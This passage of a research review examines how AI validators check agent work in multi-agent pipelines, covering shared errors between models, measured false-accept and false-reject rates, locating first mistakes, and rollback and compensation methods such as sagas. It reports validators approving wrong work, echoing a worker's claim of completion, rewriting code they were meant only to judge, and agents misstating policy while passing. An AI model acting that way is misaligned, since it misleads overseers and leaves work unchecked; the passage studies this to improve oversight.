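Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also shared more errors. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with a rise in agreement of about 5.5 points, more than twice the effect of a shared company. This may be partly because strong models mostly fail on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. A third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, showed the same link between accuracy and shared errors.

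The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it can't serve as the acceptance rate in the formula for undetected errors. That rate covers every question the worker got wrong, including those the validator would get right. Suppose the worker makes 100 errors and the validator, answering alone, would be wrong on 40 of those questions. If the two models give the same answer on 60% of those 40, they share 24 wrong answers. A validator that approved only answers matching its own would accept 24% of the worker's errors. The true rate could be higher, because seeing a finished answer may persuade the validator, or lower, because the validator may spot a flaw even when it can't solve the problem.

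Kim and colleagues also simulated that kind of validator by using one model's answers as the answer key and marking other models against it. The judges overrated less accurate models, and often overrated those from their own company more. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong wherever their own were wrong. Researchers often call a judge's leniency towards its own or related models self-preference. Here, shared mistakes were enough to produce it, even without a preference for a familiar style.

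Lu and colleagues come closest to measuring the acceptance rate directly. They had models check solutions to problems from nine benchmarks. The solutions came from the same model, others in its family, or models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong solutions from themselves or their own family more often, but accepted those from other families slightly less often. Checking across families also brought the largest gain, which they define as the share of approved answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. The gain was smaller when the solver's and validator's solutions were more alike.

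This is good evidence against using a strong worker model as its own validator, but it covers only open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Models counted as different families can also share a developer, as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 do.

Gorbett and colleagues found less benefit from mixing model families. They studied probes, small classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity instead of its text answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, that share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families. However, the models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett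 and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

Kadaboina's pilot also suggests that a mixed panel can lose more through weak members than it gains from variety. A panel of three Claude models rejected 27% of the correct programs by majority vote. A panel that combined the smallest of those Claude models with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and so drew on three developers, rejected 47%. Both panels caught 98% of the planted bugs. The panels differed in ability as well as in origin, and some of the supposedly correct programs contained bugs that their tests had missed.

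### Shared errors in newer models

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) looked for shared failures among 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%, so it underestimated how often all the models failed together. The count is small, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a universal failure.

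Chen also compared 15 of the models by developer. On a mix of standard benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.53 for two models from the same developer and 0.46 for two from different developers. On a harder benchmark, it was 0.40 for the same developer and 0.38 for different developers. Pairing models from different developers therefore removed only a small part of the correlation. Like Kim and colleagues' 60%, these figures are limited because they come from models answering questions rather than validators judging answers.

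Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on natural language inference, the task that validators use to compare two statements. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 pairs of texts, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

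9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same average correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of these cases, the judges reported a contradiction where most people saw none. A pipeline that rolls back work whenever several models agree on a contradiction could therefore undo sound work. The dataset deliberately includes many pairs on which people disagree, so shared errors are probably less common when the facts are clear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher error correlations in forecasting, which also involves a lot of uncertainty.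 Correlations between pairs of models (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) were 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write their own versions of a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. The very high reliability expected of this method depends on the versions failing independently.

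John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently.

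Supporters of N-version programming, including Avižienis, objected that the students had not followed the method's development rules and that a university exercise was a poor guide to professional practice. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only the assumption of independence. They had claimed that calculations based on independence could badly overstate the benefit of using several versions, not that there was none.

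A later analysis of the faults found that some programmers made the same logical mistake, while others made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. The second finding means that a validator can fail on the same inputs as the model it checks, even if the two models share only the difficult task.

### New evidence, and who chooses it

Besides rereading an output, a validator or even the worker itself can check it by running a program, inspecting a file or querying a booking system. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied such self-checks in ten agents that work through a computer's command line. For each of 89 tasks, they found the point where an agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that solution and scored it with the official test. They then compared the score with the result of the agent's first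 round of checks.

In one run, an agent had to complete a formal proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. A proof checker rejected its first attempt and reported which line was wrong. The agent fixed that line, and the checker accepted the corrected proof.

The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions. They detected 61% of the wrong ones and repaired about half of those. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time on average, but when a check found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. These figures are approximate because three language models labelled the checks, and on 20 runs that people had reviewed, the models got all the labels right in 77% to 87% of cases.

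Multiplying each agent's error rate by the share of its errors that it missed gives the undetected errors after the first round.

| Agent's model | First solutions that were wrong | Share of these not detected | Wrong and undetected, of all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88% | 30% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59% | 51% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 46% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 42% | 21% |
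| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 50% | 26% |

GPT-5.5 made far fewer errors than the small Qwen model but missed a larger share of them, so nearly the same share of its solutions was wrong and undetected. A stronger model's remaining errors are probably harder to find, so this doesn't mean GPT-5.5 was worse at checking. In the end, 79% of its solutions were correct, compared with 27% of the Qwen model's. GPT-5.5 repaired three quarters of the errors it detected, while the Qwen model repaired a quarter, and in later checks GPT-5.5 must have found some of the errors it had first missed.

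Luo and colleagues did not test separate validators, so we can't tell from their results whether one would have caught more. But the results do show that being able to gather new evidence is not enough when the worker decides what to look for. An agent that misunderstands a requirement is likely to write a test with the same misunderstanding. In the trip example, the hotel agent could ask the hotel whether its reservation for 10 June exists, and the hotel would truthfully confirm it. Only asking the airline about the arrival date would reveal the mistake.

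## How often do validators miss errors or reject correct work?

Luo and colleagues studied agents that checked their own work. Measuring a separate validator requires tasks that a program can grade independently and a way to keep the validator from doing the worker's job. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) meets both requirements by giving each agent its own operating-system permissions.

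A planner reads the full requirements but cannot change files. The worker (the "executor") edits files and runs commands, but sees only a short brief and whatever the planner passes on. The validator (the "verifier") reads the requirements, the finished files and the worker's test logs, then returns pass or fail. It cannot run anything. Most tasks involve repairing software or data pipelines. A script grades each submission and passes it only if it meets every check.

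In the main test of validators, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini filled the three roles in all 27 combinations. Each combination attempted 25 tasks, three times each. Of the 2,025 runs, 1,083 ended with a verdict.

| Validator | Wrong submissions approved | Correct submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) |
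| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

The validators rarely rejected correct work but approved about half of the wrong work. This false-accept rate combines all verdicts, more than half of which came from GPT-5.4 Mini. It would be 58% if each model counted equally.

The other 942 runs had no verdict because the software failed, time ran out or the validator never finished its turn. Assuming that all 942 submissions were wrong, the false-accept rate falls to 22.3% if missing verdicts count as rejections and rises to 77% if they count as acceptances. Counting them as rejections is safer, but nearly half of all runs would then trigger a rollback without anyone having found a fault.

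Faulty grading scripts may have marked some correct submissions as wrong, so Kim and colleagues audited 90 tasks and kept 57 in which the script accepted at least one known solution and the models' results differed. Where applicable, they also deliberately broke a working solution to test whether the script would reject it. On the audited tasks, validators approved 38.7% of wrong submissions, so faulty grading may explain part of the original figure but not most of it.

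Human validators were no stricter. They approved the work in all 11 sessions with three-person teams, even though it met only 60% of the script's checks on average. The sample is small and most of the tasks were hard.

### Approving, echoing and rewriting

Kim and colleagues examined the 384 false accepts and found three recurring patterns. Some validators, most often Haiku 4.5, approved the work without looking at the worker's evidence. Others, most often Gemini 3 Flash, repeated the worker's claim that it had finished but did not compare the work with the requirements. Still others tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it.

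In a separate comparison on 25 tasks, validators tried to edit the code 256 times when only the prompt told each agent its role, and 72 times when permissions enforced the roles. The teams passed about the same share of tasks in both setups, at 42.7% and 40.5%. A team's success rate therefore doesn't show whether its validator is changing the work instead of only checking it, which would leave the final version unchecked.

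Hiding the worker's claims from the validator to prevent echoing would probably do little if the validator can read the code. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested a version of this with 21 coding agents and 100 software issues. Three judges saw the agent's patch (its proposed code change) alone, with the agent's own closing message, or with a closing message from another task. Adding the agent's own message changed the judges' false-accept rates by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, and no change was distinguishable from zero.

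Seeing another verdict had a much larger effect. Kim and colleagues had three models regrade 285 runs. The models agreed closely with one another when they could see the script's verdict (kappa 0.74), but barely more than chance when they couldn't (kappa 0.07). A second validator that sees the first one's verdict may therefore mostly repeat it.

The regrading also suggests that leniency depends on the setting, not just the model. Without the script's verdict, Haiku 4.5 passed 11% of the runs, but as a team's validator it had approved 72% of submissions. The two sets of runs differed, but the script passed 14% of one and 30% of the other, a difference too small to explain the gap.

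### Teams that did better without a validator

In another experiment, Gemini 3 Flash filled every role on 155 tasks. Each submission's partial score was the share of the script's checks that it met. Removing the validator raised the mean partial score by 5.5 points.

Validators lower scores through their objections, because the worker may damage a good solution while trying to satisfy them. Approving bad work does not lower a score by itself. In one run, the worker had a partial fix for a bug in the web framework Django. The validator requested an unnecessary safeguard, and the worker broke a previously passing test while adding it. The team met 25% of the checks, compared with 33% without a validator. Objections can also help. On a project that combined three programming languages, the validator rejected two attempts that broke the build, and the team went on to meet every check, compared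 with 45% for a single agent with full access.

The 5.5 points are weak evidence against validators in general, because Gemini 3 Flash did worst of the three in the main test. Kim and colleagues also ran 13 models on 90 tasks, with each model filling every role. Seven models passed more tasks with a validator, five passed fewer and one passed the same number. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest, passed 37.8% with a validator and 33.3% without one, a difference of only four tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 27.8% with a validator and 34.4% without one, a difference of six. Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more than 20 points with a validator, but checking may not be the reason, because both models, when working alone, did much worse with the full requirements than without them, which is hard to explain.

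### What an approval is worth

A validator that doesn't improve the work can still be useful if it stops the pipeline from relying on bad results. The simulated shop described earlier isolates this benefit, because its validator ran only after the agent had finished and could not send work back for repair.

The validator's check raised the share of correct results from 40% (92 of 229) to 58% (76 of 130). The 130 are the results that the validator did not reject, including six that the agent never claimed to have finished.

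For any validator, the size of the improvement follows from this formula:

odds that an approved result is correct = odds before the check × (share of correct results approved ÷ share of wrong results approved)

The ratio in brackets measures how informative a validator's approval is. A ratio of 1 means the validator approves correct and wrong results at the same rate, so its approval provides no information about whether a result is correct. In the shop, the validator approved 83% of correct results and 39% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2.1. The other rows of the table are based on counts reported by Kim and colleagues.

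| Validator | Ratio | Correct before the check | Correct among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, six models | 2.1 | 40% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.7 | 22% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 30% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.06 | 43% | 45% |

Each of the three TeamBench validators approved work that was correct 41% to 45% of the time. But GPT-5.4 Mini's check nearly doubled the share of correct work, while Gemini 3 Flash's barely raised it.

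The shop's combined rate also hides large differences between models, each of which checked its own work. The results that Zhang and colleagues report for each model imply these counts:

| Model | Correct results | Wrong results approved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 of 48 | 14 of 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 of 42 | 10 of 16 |
| GLM-4 Air | 24 of 48 | 9 of 24 |
| GLM-4 Flash | 4 of 48 | 12 of 44 |
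| Qwen Turbo | 4 of 33 | 3 of 29 |
| Claude Haiku | 4 of 10 | 0 of 6 |

The two DeepSeek models performed best but approved 24 of their 34 wrong results. GLM-4 Flash and Qwen Turbo, which rarely succeeded, approved only 15 of their 73. Even if DeepSeek V4 Pro's validator approved all 30 of its correct results, only 68% of the results it approved were correct, compared with 63% of all its results. The groups are small, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that strong models are poor at detecting their own mistakes.

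Zhang and colleagues ran the same check on a smaller set of airline tasks. The validator again rejected 61% of wrong results (25 of 41), but it also rejected 41% of correct ones (7 of 17), compared with 17% on the shop tasks.

### Correct results from broken procedures

The shop's grader checks only the result, not how the agent reached it. An agent that gives the customer false information about the returns policy but grants the right refund can still pass. If a validator rejects that agent's work, the tables above count it as a false reject.

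*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined this problem on an earlier version of the same benchmark, with agents built on GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3. A GPT-5 judge read the company's policy and the full record of each run. It checked whether the agent had obeyed the rules, described them correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Depending on the model and the kind of task, between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes failed at least one of these checks. Those shares depend on the judge's accuracy, but they suggest that some of the 16 "correct" results rejected in the shop may have deserved rejection.

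A validator can also follow a policy too literally. Li had GPT-6 Sol judge customer-service conversations from the same earlier benchmark. It accepted only 7% of failed conversations but rejected 79% of successful ones. Under one policy rule, an agent should not call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Every conversation by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule at least once. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its explanations for rejecting that agent's successful conversations, but in none of its explanations for rejecting GPT-4o's.

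The rejection had some basis in the policy's wording. But if such a rejection triggered a rollback, the pipeline would cancel a correct refund because of a rule about message order. A validator's criteria need to specify which violations justify undoing work and which only need to be recorded.

### Finding the first mistake

To keep the good part of a failed run, a pipeline needs to know where the run went wrong, and a verdict on the whole run does not show this. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRAVERSE, a benchmark that measures how well models can find that point. It has 1,423 single-agent runs, of which 600 are on software repairs, 721 on command-line tasks and 102 on biological data analysis. The longest run has 200 steps.

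Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent made a decision that changed something, the decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it took the task off course. Agreement between them (kappa) was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. A third annotator settled disagreements, and the researchers discarded the few runs still unresolved.

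Six models then looked for the first mistake in each failed run and judged whether each run had failed. The last two columns show approximate error rates derived from the reported precision and recall.

| Judge | First mistake found, software | First mistake found, terminal | Failed software runs missed | Correct software runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 18% | 55% |
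| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 29% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 38% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 34% | 39% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 19.1% | 22.7% | 26% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 68% | 17% |

No judge found the exact step of the first mistake in even a third of the software or terminal runs. They often came close. GPT-5.5, for example, was within three steps in 49% of failed software runs. The biology runs were much shorter, at about ten steps on average, and GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 63% of the failed ones.

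Rahman and colleagues say that detecting a failed run is much easier than locating the mistake, and cite F1 scores of up to 88% for detection on terminal tasks. F1 penalises both missed failures and false alarms, but three quarters of the terminal runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored 86%. GPT-5.5 came close to doing that, flagging 98% of the failed terminal runs and about 80% of the correct ones. Even Opus 4.6, the most lenient judge, flagged about half of the correct runs.

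According to the annotations, the last step was correct in itself in more than four out of five failed software and terminal runs. A check at the end may therefore miss many of these failures if the validator reads only the latest messages, as the one in the shop does.

Rejecting a run at its first mistake can also be premature. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of software runs, where failing tests often revealed the problem, but in only 19% of terminal runs. An immediate rollback would therefore have been unnecessary far more often in software runs than in terminal runs.

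### Training a small validator

Rahman and colleagues used 1,904 labelled software and terminal runs to train Scout, a model with only four billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate step-by-step analyses written by Gemini 3 Flash, which was given the correct labels. They then trained it further on the same runs, rewarding it for matching the labels.

The design of the reward matters because most steps are correct. The main part multiplies the share of correct steps Scout recognises by the share of mistakes it catches, so calling every step correct earns nothing from this part on a failed run. Averaging the two shares would give that strategy half of this part. A smaller part depends on whether Scout correctly judges if the run failed.

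On 258 runs held out of training, Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the frontier judges, and this ability carried over to the biology tasks, which were not in its training data. This suggests that the frontier judges' poor results come partly from a lack of training on the task.

The researchers also used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. Scout estimated the probability that each attempt was correct, and the system kept the one with the highest estimate.

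| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | Gemini 3 Flash chooses | Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | Scout chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 80.9% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 77.4% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is seven or eight of its 89 tasks. On SWE-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 76.8% in a single attempt, so choosing with Scout beat the best single agent by only about one point. On the biology tasks, Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

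Choosing the best of several attempts is easier for a validator than acting as a gate, because it only has to rank the attempts and does not need a cut-off for acceptable work. The worker has to do the whole task several times, though. In the trip example, a pipeline could draft five itineraries and keep the best, but it could not sensibly buy five sets of flights.

### Why an error rate does not carry over

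Li shows that a validator's published error rates could be far off when applied to a new pipeline. Li collected the patches that 35 versions of one simple coding agent, most built on different models, had written for the same 250 software issues. Each judge saw the issue and the patch, and Li compared its verdict with the project's test results.

| Judge | Median false-accept rate | Range across the 35 agents | Median false-reject rate |
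|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are newer than the validators in the main TeamBench experiment, still accepted many failed patches. Claude Opus 5.5 also treated different agents' patches differently, but it judged only part of the data because of an outage.

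Much of the variation in validator error depends on the worker. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Across agents, success rate and false acceptance rate correlated at 0.76 to 0.87. Li found the same pattern in eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands. Upgrading the worker may therefore cause an unchanged validator to accept a larger share of failed work.

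The tests are imperfect too. A separate model with access to the maintainers' solution disagreed with the test result for 23% of the sampled failed patches that most judges had accepted. But these disagreements were no more common for strong agents than for weak ones, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern.

Error rates also depend on the mix of tasks. On the software issues, judges accepted failed patches less often when more of the other agents had solved the issue. But on a set of web-browsing tasks, they accepted failures more often when other agents had succeeded (23% to 26% of the time) than when none had (12%). GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of failed patches but only 7% of failed customer-service conversations.

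The reliability of a validator's verdicts also depends on how much of the work is wrong, as the earlier calculation for a twenty-step run showed. If the shop's workers improved from 40% to 90% correct and the validator's error rates stayed the same, about 95% of the results it accepted would be correct, but 72% of the results it rejected would also be correct, compared with 16% in the original shop.

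Developers sometimes use a validator's known error rates to estimate how often a new worker is right. If the validator approves a share *a* of correct outputs and *b* of wrong ones, and *q* is the share of all outputs that it approves, the estimate is

(*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose that *a* was 90% and *b* was 60% for the old worker. The new worker is also right 60% of the time, but its errors are more convincing, so the validator approves 69% of them. The validator approves 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.69 = 81.6% of all the new worker's outputs. The formula, still using the old value of *b*, gives an accuracy of (0.816 − 0.60) / 0.30 = 72%. The more convincing errors raised the approval rate by only 3.6 percentage points, but dividing by the small gap between *a* and *b* turned this into a 12-point overestimate of accuracy.

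Li tested this correction on 20 pairs of old and new agents, using three judges for each pair. In 59 of the 60 comparisons, the correction made the estimated difference between the two agents less accurate. It raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

A safer approach is to grade a sample of the current worker's outputs by a trusted method, and to grade a new sample when the worker changes. Adding the judge's verdicts does little to reduce the grading needed. With 80 tasks graded for both versions of the worker, the 95% interval for the difference between versions was 14.9 points wide on average, and adding the verdicts narrowed it only to 14.2.

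## When a check fails, how does the system choose what to undo?

After a validator rejects a step, the system still has to choose how much work to undo. If the hotel agent has booked the Berlin room starting on the wrong night, the orchestrator could change the date, cancel the room and rerun the agent, or cancel every booking and plan the trip again. Each option removes the error, but the last also cancels a flight that was booked correctly.

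### Five possible responses

| Response | When it fits | Example from the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the output in place | The fault is small and the right value is known | The itinerary gives a hotel's coordinates instead of its address |
| Retry the step | Nobody has acted on the output yet | The hotel agent proposes a room that exceeds the budget |
| Restore a checkpoint | Other work inside the pipeline builds on the error | Three agents have drafted plans around a wrong arrival date |
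| Compensate completed steps | The error has reached an outside system | The hotel has confirmed a room for the wrong night |
| Stop and ask a person | No option satisfies the request, or the evidence is unclear | Every hotel in Cologne is full |

The choice depends mainly on how far the error has spread, and one error may need several responses. To correct a hotel booking for the wrong night in Berlin, the system might cancel the room, restore the draft itinerary and then retry the hotel agent.

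The choice also depends on the cause of the failure. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a recovery method in which a reviewer model decides whether an agent should continue or go back. The reviewer's instructions require it to consider two other explanations before ordering a rollback. An action may have failed because something it needed was missing, such as the traveller's name on a booking form, which the agent can supply. Or the agent may believe something that the record contradicts. The agent should then continue with the correct information because, in the words of the instructions, "Rollback cannot fix a belief".

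The system should also weigh the cost of undoing work against the chance that the rejection is right. If *p* is the probability that the rejected output is wrong, *L* the loss from leaving it and *U* the cost of undoing it, then undoing is worth it when *pL* > *U*. If a wrong hotel date would cost $400 and cancelling costs $150, cancelling is worth it only if more than 37.5% of such rejections are right. In the simulated shop, 84% were right. With the better workers imagined in the previous section, only 28% would be right, and it would be better to ask the airline for the arrival date before cancelling.

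### Compensating in reverse order

A conventional database transaction takes effect as a whole or not at all. The trip can't easily work that way, because the airline, the railway and both hotels would have to hold their places until all of them had agreed. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described an alternative in *Sagas* (1987). A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones that take effect immediately, and pairs each step *T* with a compensation *C*. If step *j* fails, the system reverses the completed steps, starting with the latest:

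*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, (*T*ⱼ fails), *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Chang and Geng apply this pattern to agents in SagaLLM. Suppose the agents have booked the flight to Berlin, the Berlin hotel and the train, and then find that the Cologne hotel has sold out. The saga proceeds as follows:

1. The train agent cancels the train to Cologne.
2. The hotel agent cancels the Berlin hotel.
3. The flight agent cancels the flight to Berlin.

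The system has not booked the return flight yet, so it has nothing to cancel there. It also has nothing to cancel in Cologne, because that booking never took effect. If the hotel had confirmed a room and the validator had then rejected it, the list would start with cancelling that room.

The reverse order helps if something interrupts the process. After the first cancellation, the traveller still has a flight and a hotel that fit together. If the system had started with the flight and then crashed, the traveller would have a room and a train ticket in Germany but no way to get there.

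Because SagaLLM saves the details of each booking, another component can cancel it if the original agent is no longer available. The system then returns an error report to the planner, which revises the itinerary. The user approves the new version before booking resumes.

### Which bookings can stand

Followed literally, the saga cancels three good bookings because one hotel is full. SagaLLM therefore also keeps a dependency graph, which records that one operation depends on another under a stated condition. For the trip, the graph might contain these links:

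- The Berlin hotel depends on the outbound flight, because check-in must follow arrival.
- The train depends on the Berlin hotel, because it must leave on the day of check-out.
- The Cologne hotel depends on the train, because check-in must follow its arrival.
- The return flight depends on the Cologne hotel, because it must leave after check-out.

When a step fails, the system follows the links forward from it. Nothing booked so far depends on the Cologne hotel, so the outbound flight, the Berlin hotel and the train can stay booked while the hotel agent looks for another room in Cologne. If the railway cancelled the train after all five bookings had gone through, the Cologne hotel and the return flight might have to change, but the outbound flight and the Berlin hotel would not.

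The system can keep a booking in question if its condition still holds. For example, the Cologne hotel can stay booked if a later train arrives the same evening. Conditions can also combine with "and" and "or", so the hotel could depend on either a train or a rental car.

The graph records what each booking needs, but not its purpose. If every hotel in Cologne is full for both nights, the train ticket remains valid in the graph, although the traveller now has little reason to use it. The planner has to notice this, or someone has to add a link making the train depend on a room. Chang and Geng describe the process for the trip, but their experiments used the dinner and wedding schedules, so they have not measured how often the graph leads to the right cancellations.

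Undoing too little can be as bad as undoing too much. In Chang and Geng's Mnemosyne, every compensation is a proposal that the admission gate must admit. The gate rejects any compensation that would undo a step while another step that depends on it remains in force. For example, it would reject an agent's attempt to cancel the outbound flight for a refund while the Berlin hotel booking still depends on that flight. The saga's reverse order satisfies this rule at every step, because it cancels each booking only after cancelling those that depend on it.

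Ordinary workflow software does not necessarily enforce such a rule. Chang and Geng ran four test cases on Temporal, an engine that schedules and retries long workflows, with conventional checks on format, permitted states and duplicate requests. The cases were a valid repair, an out-of-date plan, a repair that destroyed evidence, and a compensation that stranded a dependent step. Temporal let all four through with these checks alone, but only the valid repair passed when Mnemosyne's gate was added. The test does not measure how common the gap is, because the cases were chosen to show it. Chang and Geng also acknowledge that developers could write the missing rules into their own applications.

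### Repairing part of a plan

A prepared compensation covers only a failure that somebody foresaw. For other disruptions, Mnemosyne constructs a repair while the plan is running, in three phases:

1. The system submits the report of the disruption to the gate. Once the gate admits it, the repair works from the updated state instead of the old plan.
2. The system traces the consequences forward along dependencies that are still in force, to find the smallest set of later steps that must change.
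3. It moves or reassigns only those steps.

The system limits the number of repair rounds and the total amount the repair may change the plan. A program, not the agent proposing the repair, determines whether each change is reversible and blocks any that isn't. The finished repair then goes back through the gate like any other proposal. If the repair exceeds either limit, the system returns to the latest restore point and runs compensating actions for everything that came after that point.

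Chang and Geng prove an upper bound on the time this takes. With at most *K* rounds, *N* affected jobs, *M* machines and at most *O* operations per job, the time grows at most in proportion to *KN*(*M* + *O*). The bound does not depend on the number of unaffected jobs.

A second disruption may arrive before the first repair is complete. Suppose the railway cancels the train while the hotel agent is looking for a new room in Cologne. Mnemosyne keeps a list of every disruption that no admitted repair has dealt with. It adds the train to the list, discards the unfinished repair, and starts again from the restore point to address both problems. Chang and Geng interrupted repairs in this way in 12 test scenarios. The gate rejected all 12 outdated repairs, and the final repairs accounted for every disruption.

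They also compared local repair with recalculating the whole remaining plan, using a separate scheduling program that follows the same protocol. One machine broke down in each of six workshop schedules, and both methods always found a workable schedule.

| | Local repair | Full recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Operations changed (mean) | 7.2 | 59.8 |
| Jobs affected (mean) | 1.8 | 8 |
| Change in total duration (median) | 0 | −654 |
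| Combined cost (mean) | 58.0 | 161.8 |
| Combined cost (median) | 53.5 | 125.0 |

Full recalculation produced much shorter schedules because it could rearrange all the unfinished work. Local repair did better only on the combined cost, which adds penalties for disturbance to the change in duration. Each change to the order of jobs on a machine adds ten points, and full recalculation made a median of 79 such changes. Lowering that penalty from ten to eight would take roughly 158 points off its combined cost, about twice the gap between the two methods' medians. The comparison shows how little local repair disturbs, but whether that justifies a longer schedule depends on how much the changes matter. Recalculating makes sense for a draft itinerary with nothing booked, because changes are almost free, but once the agents have made the bookings, every change may carry a fee.

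### When the repair makes things worse

A repair can satisfy every declared rule and still do damage. This is a particular worry for agents that repair cloud services, because restarting the wrong component may take down others that were working. STRATUS, a 2025 multi-agent system that does this work, has a safety property called transactional no-regression. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, describes the property as playing the role of a rollback mechanism.

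In its simplest form, a no-regression rule compares the system before and after each attempted repair. Let *d*(*s*) measure how badly the system is doing in state *s*, for instance by counting failed services. If an attempt takes the system from *s* to *s*′, then

- keep *s*′ if *d*(*s*′) ≤ *d*(*s*);
- otherwise undo the attempt, return to *s* and try something else.

Suppose three services are down. An agent restarts a database, and two more services fail, so the system undoes the restart. A second attempt leaves only two services down, so the system keeps it. From then on, the system keeps an attempt only if it leaves no more than two services down. Each state the system keeps is therefore no worse than the one it started from.

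The guarantee holds only if the undo returns the system to *s* and the measure captures the damage; a count of failed services, for example, would miss lost data. The rule also doesn't cover the time during an attempt, when more services may be down, and an agent can satisfy it by changing nothing. According to the survey, the evidence for rollback and related practices in agent systems comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, with only one study of agent applications in production.

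### Choosing a checkpoint

When the damage is confined to the pipeline's own files and conversations, the system can restore a checkpoint, but it has to choose which one. Going back too far discards good work, and not going back far enough leaves the cause of the failure in place. To avoid both problems, Yu and colleagues restore the latest checkpoint at which that cause is absent.

In the example with the ambiguous label, the flight agent hands over "date: 10 June", the hotel agent drafts a reservation, and the train agent plans around that reservation. Restoring a checkpoint from just before the hotel draft would keep the most work, but it would also keep the misleading label. The latest checkpoint without the label comes just before the flight agent's handoff.

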